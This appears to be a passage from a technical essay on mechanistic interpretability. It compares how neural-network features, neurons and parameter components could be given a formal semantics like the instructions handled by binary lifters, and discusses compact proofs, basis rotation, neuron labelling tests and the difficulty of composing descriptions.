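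There are 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The result is exact, but each additional number in the input makes the computation more than 64 times as long. A compact proof uses an understanding of the network to get a bound with less computation.

In the transformers, the attention head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies what it attends to. For the input 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 39s together, so the output is 40.

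The first shortcut is a theorem about these transformers. If one is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about a four-millionth of the work. Still shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about how they combine:

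| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one part, with crude error bounds | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The transformers are equally accurate in every row, so the shortfall comes from what the proof fails to capture. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length gave tighter bounds for transformers whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. We can therefore judge an explanation of the network by how tight a bound it gives. A misunderstanding of the network will loosen the bound, but the bound will still be valid.

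*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing explanations obtained by other methods, because the bound measures accuracy and the proof's length measures simplicity. It cites later work with the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Ladner and Althoff (2026) and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) give proofs about GPT-2, a real language model, but only for one or two layers at a time.

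Accumulated error is the main obstacle to larger proofs. Gross and colleagues could replace the matrix of attention scores with a much simpler one with little added error. But when they separately simplified each of the matrices whose product it is, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became worthless. In the real network the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but there may be no short explanation of why. They suggest that future work could settle for guarantees about the typical case.

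### Why proofs about lifters combine

A lifter avoids this problem because its translation of each instruction is supposed to be exact. For an instruction i with translation t, correctness means that

`⟦t⟧(s) = ⟦i⟧(s)` for every state s

Because the meanings of instructions compose, checking each instruction separately is enough to cover a sequence of any length.

Small errors in each step could add up to a large error in the whole program. Suppose each step of a translation were right for 99.9% of the states that reach it. In the worst case, every step would fail on different inputs. For the 847 instructions of ChaCha20 that Palmskog and colleagues lifted, the guarantee would then cover only about 15% of inputs, and for 1,000 instructions it would cover none.

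Lifters also avoid the problem of flexible maps, because their developers decide before any test that the machine's register `eax` corresponds to the variable `eax` in the intermediate representation. Nobody has to search for where a program stores `eax`, so a check cannot succeed merely because the search was too powerful. Two lifters may write the same instruction differently, as with the two formulas for the carry flag, but an analyst can use either version once a solver has shown that they agree.

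The first stage of the D-RASP method resembles lifting in both respects. Its variables come from the network's own weights instead of a trained map, and the proof that the program matches the network proceeds layer by layer, given the assumption about layer normalization. Pruning differs from lifting because the damage from each deletion depends on what else has been deleted. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore have to test the pruned program as a whole, against their 90% threshold.

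## Is missing semantics or unknown units the deeper gap?

Proofs about lifted code combine because each instruction has an exact meaning, regardless of the instructions around it. A neural network's features have no comparable semantics, and researchers also disagree about which features a network has. The second problem is more basic, because researchers have to identify the features before they can define what each one means.

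### What a semantics for features would need

The tiny language of constants and sums, the first example of a formal semantics, has everything that features would need as well:

1. A list of units. The language contains constants and sums and nothing else.
2. A mathematical object for each unit. `C 2` stands for the number 2.
3. A rule of composition. The value of a sum is the sum of the values of its parts.
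4. A claim about actual runs that could be false. If the rules give 6 and a program prints 7, there is an error in one of them.

The first three are part of the mathematics, and the fourth connects the mathematics to a real machine. Developers check the fourth when they test a lifter against hardware.

| | Tensor operations | Features |
|---|---|---|
| List of units | The operations in the architecture | Several rival lists |
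| Mathematical object | A function from arrays to arrays | Exact for a neuron or direction, vague for its label |
| Rule of composition | One function's output is the next one's input | None for labels |
| Claim that could be false | The output for every input | Mostly claims about single features |

Tensor operations meet all four requirements, apart from the informal definitions in ONNX, which people can repair. Statements about runs based on these operations can be false. For example, the equation for the three-neuron max network gives 1 for an input on which the network returns 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

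For features, even listing the units is difficult. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows a unit to be any function that turns the network's input into a single number, which excludes very little. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) asks for a one-to-one match between features and concepts, but checking the match requires knowing how many concepts a layer contains. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that Anthropic once extracted about 34 million features from a model and believed this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, though nobody had specified what a complete set would be.

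The second requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That is a mathematical function, as exact as the meaning of `add`. The label that a researcher gives the neuron, such as "Titanic", has no exact meaning. It might stand for the set of all passages about the Titanic, but nobody has defined exactly which passages belong to that set. Machine code has the same gap, since the semantics of `add` does not specify whether the numbers being added are salaries. A semantics for labeled features would therefore have to provide more than a lifter does.

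Labels also don't compose. Suppose one neuron detects windows, another detects wheels, and each label is right for 95% of images. Both labels are then right for between 90% and 95% of images, depending on how the errors overlap. A car neuron that takes both neurons as input also depends on how strongly they fire, which the labels leave out.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a rule of composition. It proposes that networks implicitly use tensor product representations, which combine each item with its role and add up the results. "Ann thanked Bob" would become

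`Ann ⊗ subject + Bob ⊗ object`

where `u ⊗ v` is the table of all products of an entry of u and an entry of v. "Bob thanked Ann" gives a different sum, so the order of the names is not lost. This is a real rule for building the representation of a whole from its parts. It does not describe what later layers do with the result, so it is closer to a description of a program's data structures than of its instructions.

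*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six levels of falsifiable claims. The lowest is that the activations contain some information about the feature. The highest is that an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. An instruction's semantics provides such predictions for every state of the machine. Causal abstraction can test such predictions for a network, but only after someone has proposed a program and limited the permitted maps.

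### Three views of what is missing

Olah's 2022 essay makes the best case for finding units first. A definition of `+` won't help a reverse engineer who doesn't know what the variables hold. Size alone doesn't necessarily prevent understanding, since people have often understood binaries as large as operating systems. Olah thinks a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but finds the idea of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

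Olah also doesn't expect a definition of "feature" to come before the research. The essay mentions Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which a class keeps revising its definition of a polyhedron as counterexamples appear. A semantics may similarly be easy to write once researchers know what it has to cover, but a wrong choice of units undermines all the analysis that follows. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that studying single neurons will reveal little if a network stores its information in combinations of them.

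The opposite view is that without a semantics, nobody could show that a proposed list of units was right or wrong. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in terms of causal inference. If researchers don't specify what a question such as "Is this the honesty feature?" means, even a well-designed metric may give a high score to structure that is no better than random. Automatically written descriptions of features have scored well on random structure.

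Joshi and colleagues' main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose the activations in one layer predict refusals accurately. An earlier layer might detect something else that causes both those activations and the refusals. Changing the activations and counting refusals would show whether the activations affect refusals, but not whether they are the only mechanism or whether the result holds for new prompts. Joshi and colleagues add that some distinctions cannot be drawn from a given set of examples. If sentiment and topic always change together, their method for identifying concepts will not separate a feature for one from a feature for the other.

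Bushnaq and colleagues describe a bad list of units that would pass a careless test. For each training text, someone could invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that text and declare the others unused. The list would match the network perfectly on the training data using only one component per text, but it would be a lookup table, which can be built without looking inside the network. To reject it, Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing unused components in any combination leave the output unchanged. The lookup table fails because leaving in the component for another text would disturb the output.

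CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) similarly concluded in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that questions about what exactly a circuit is, which had at first seemed like details, were the main source of confusion.

Finally, a network's tensor operations and parameters already form an exact program with a formal semantics, so perhaps all that is missing is a shorter program. Bushnaq and colleagues say that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions of activations or parameters, although the goal is a short description of the computation. They add that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a component is.

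A short description may not exist, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings that are at least ten bits shorter, so in any given language, fewer than 1 in 500 strings of n bits have a description that saves ten bits. Trained networks are not random strings, and rules such as those of grammar account for some of what they do. But the names of capital cities do not follow from a rule, so a program that matches a language model's answers has to list them. Failing to find a short description does not prove that none exists, because no algorithm can find the shortest description of every string.

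Some networks may not divide into meaningful parts. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines when a classifier divides this way, based on the boundaries between its classes. Its tests showed systematic differences between image and text classifiers.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream provides a test case in which the answer is certain. Let R be a rotation matrix. Replace every vector x in the stream by Rx, every matrix `W_in` that reads from the stream by `W_in Rᵀ`, and every matrix `W_out` that writes to it by `R W_out`. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

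`(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x`

and every layer receives the same numbers as before. Normalization that divides a vector by its length doesn't interfere, because rotation preserves length. (Any scale factors for single coordinates must first go into the next matrix.) A small example with two dimensions shows what does change:

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in the stream | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
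| Weights with which a neuron reads it | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| The neuron's input | 5 | 5 |

The original and rotated networks give the same answer to every input, and every neuron has the same activation in both. But "the second coordinate is zero" and "the neuron reads only the first coordinate" are true only of the original. Statements about the stream's coordinates therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so the coordinates can't be the units of an explanation.

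A compiler can also make arbitrary choices, such as swapping two registers throughout a function. But each register still holds one value after the swap, whereas a rotation can spread every value over all the coordinates.

This result supports the view that semantics comes first, because it follows from the meaning of the tensor operations and requires no experiment. The same reasoning shows that the neurons' axes matter to the computation, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Olah calls such axes a privileged basis. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU returns (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees to (0, −1.41), ReLU returns (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

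However, surviving this test does not make neurons the right units. A direction in the stream also survives if it is rotated with everything else, and so does a component of a weight matrix. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that features could be orthogonal, with more than enough dimensions for all of them, and still not align with neurons. The semantics of the operations can rule out some lists of units, but choosing among the rest requires evidence about what networks actually do.

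### Size when the units are known

D-RASP's units are known, except for MLP outputs, and they compose exactly if layer normalization is linear. Yet the exact translation of one small model was over 16 million lines long, and missing units or semantics cannot explain most of that difficulty. Pruning cut this program to three lines, but the method found no short program for many other models.

But the length depends on the choice of units. D-RASP programs are long partly because they trace everything back to the input, and the right new variable can make a description much shorter. For example, the rules for brackets nested up to four deep are simple in terms of the current depth, but the extracted program has no variable for depth.

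Looking for a short description therefore partly means looking for units that make it short. This brings Olah's view closer to the view that only brevity is missing. But Olah's comparison with operating systems suggests that enough work will succeed, while the counting argument allows that it may not.

### Parameter components

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model meets more of the four requirements than most proposals. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components and a remainder:

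`W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + remainder`

A component takes the dot product of its vector v with the incoming activations and writes the result along its vector u. A second network predicts which components matter at each position in a text. During training, the method removes the components predicted not to matter, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and penalizes changes in the output.

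The 24 decomposed matrices gave about 10,000 components in use, of which 205 matter at an average position. The components form a definite list, and each has an exact meaning. Components of the same matrix combine by addition.

Composition fails at the nonlinear functions. The researchers drew graphs of how components influence one another when the model performs tasks such as closing a bracket. But they acknowledge that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph. It records how strongly one component affected another but omits the function that connects them. A lifter with this limitation would show that `add` depends on two registers, but not that it adds them.

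The decomposition also implies things about the model's runs, and some of them are false. Using only the components that supposedly matter raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 2.71 to about 3. The original model had reached that level after roughly a tenth of its training. The "unused" components also affect the output. Removing them in the most harmful way found by a 20-step search changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. A 160-step search found a way that changed them by 25.

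Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance to such searches is too much to ask, because a search can exploit faint noise in parts that hardly matter. That seems reasonable, but they don't know how much resistance is enough. Without enough, explanations of single inputs may not add up to an explanation of the model.

They also edited one component by hand so that the model completed emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, though they had picked a task that suited the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit.

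### Neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers don't need such decompositions because most neurons are readable as they are. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%.

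On this account, neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures usually began by detecting one concept and then expanded to neighboring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, also rejects a famous example from that paper, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

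The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a reader could count these as one topic or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a formal definition, in which a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activation affects behavior connected with both. The reader must still decide when two concepts are distinct.

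Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this difficulty by examining what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

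Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is encouraging for defining a semantics, because a vector that meant something different in every layer would need a separate definition for each. However, they read the vectors with the J-lens, a tool that averages measurements from many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that very noisy measurements at some positions corrupt the average, and they present an improved version of the J-lens.

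The most direct tests of labels come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and other models had to use it:

- Given the description, a model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
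- The researchers removed a neuron and filled in the activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
- From the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is lenient because random text seldom mentions anything close to the neuron's topic. The second is much harder to pass with a vague label. All three could have failed, so these labels partly meet the fourth requirement.

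Not all evidence favors neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the directions in which activations vary most gave more complete and clearer explanations than neurons did. However, Cammarata reports that later changes in architecture made neurons in image models much easier to interpret.

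If the results for language models hold up, unknown units are a smaller obstacle than most researchers believed in 2023. Neurons and parameter components are different ways to divide a network into units, but both could be useful, just as analysts use both assembly code and an intermediate representation of the same program.

### What would remain if neurons are the right units

Size would remain a problem. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. They tested one model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, and they left intact a block that every token passes through. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% increase as the limit for 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the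 largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

These figures imply that the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing each in 20 words would take 27 million words, and describing only those needed at a single token would take nearly 6 million. Narrow behaviors need far fewer neurons. About a hundred are enough to control the model's answer on one test of subject-verb agreement. An analyst with a specific question may therefore get a short answer even if the whole model has no short description.

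Composition is a bigger problem than size. Tigges and colleagues' simulation tests one neuron's description against the damage from removing that neuron. Turning the model into a program made of descriptions would require replacing all the neurons at once while preserving the model's behavior. If every description gave the right activation 99% of the time, about 2,900 of the 286,000 neurons in use would still have the wrong activation at each token. Many of these errors might cancel or have no effect, but someone would have to show that for the whole model, as with the errors in compact proofs. Descriptions of neurons also leave out the attention layers.

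If neurons are the right units, researchers already have a complete list of them and the exact function each one computes. They lack a way to combine short descriptions of individual neurons into a short and accurate description of what the neurons do together. That gap is partly semantic, since the missing piece is a rule for composing descriptions. But there may be no such rule that is both short and accurate, in which case the view that only brevity is missing would be right.

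Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need for such work, so the change is not evidence that a full translation is impossible.

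Labels may also fail in the situations that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the work on neurons by recalling that Elhage and colleagues wanted to anticipate harmful behavior that nobody had yet seen. A label summarizes the texts on which someone has observed a neuron, so it may omit what the neuron does after a rare trigger. A small rise in average loss can also hide a complete failure on a few inputs. The definition of `DIVU` covers division by zero even if no program has ever done it. A neuron's exact function also covers every input, but its label is not guaranteed to.
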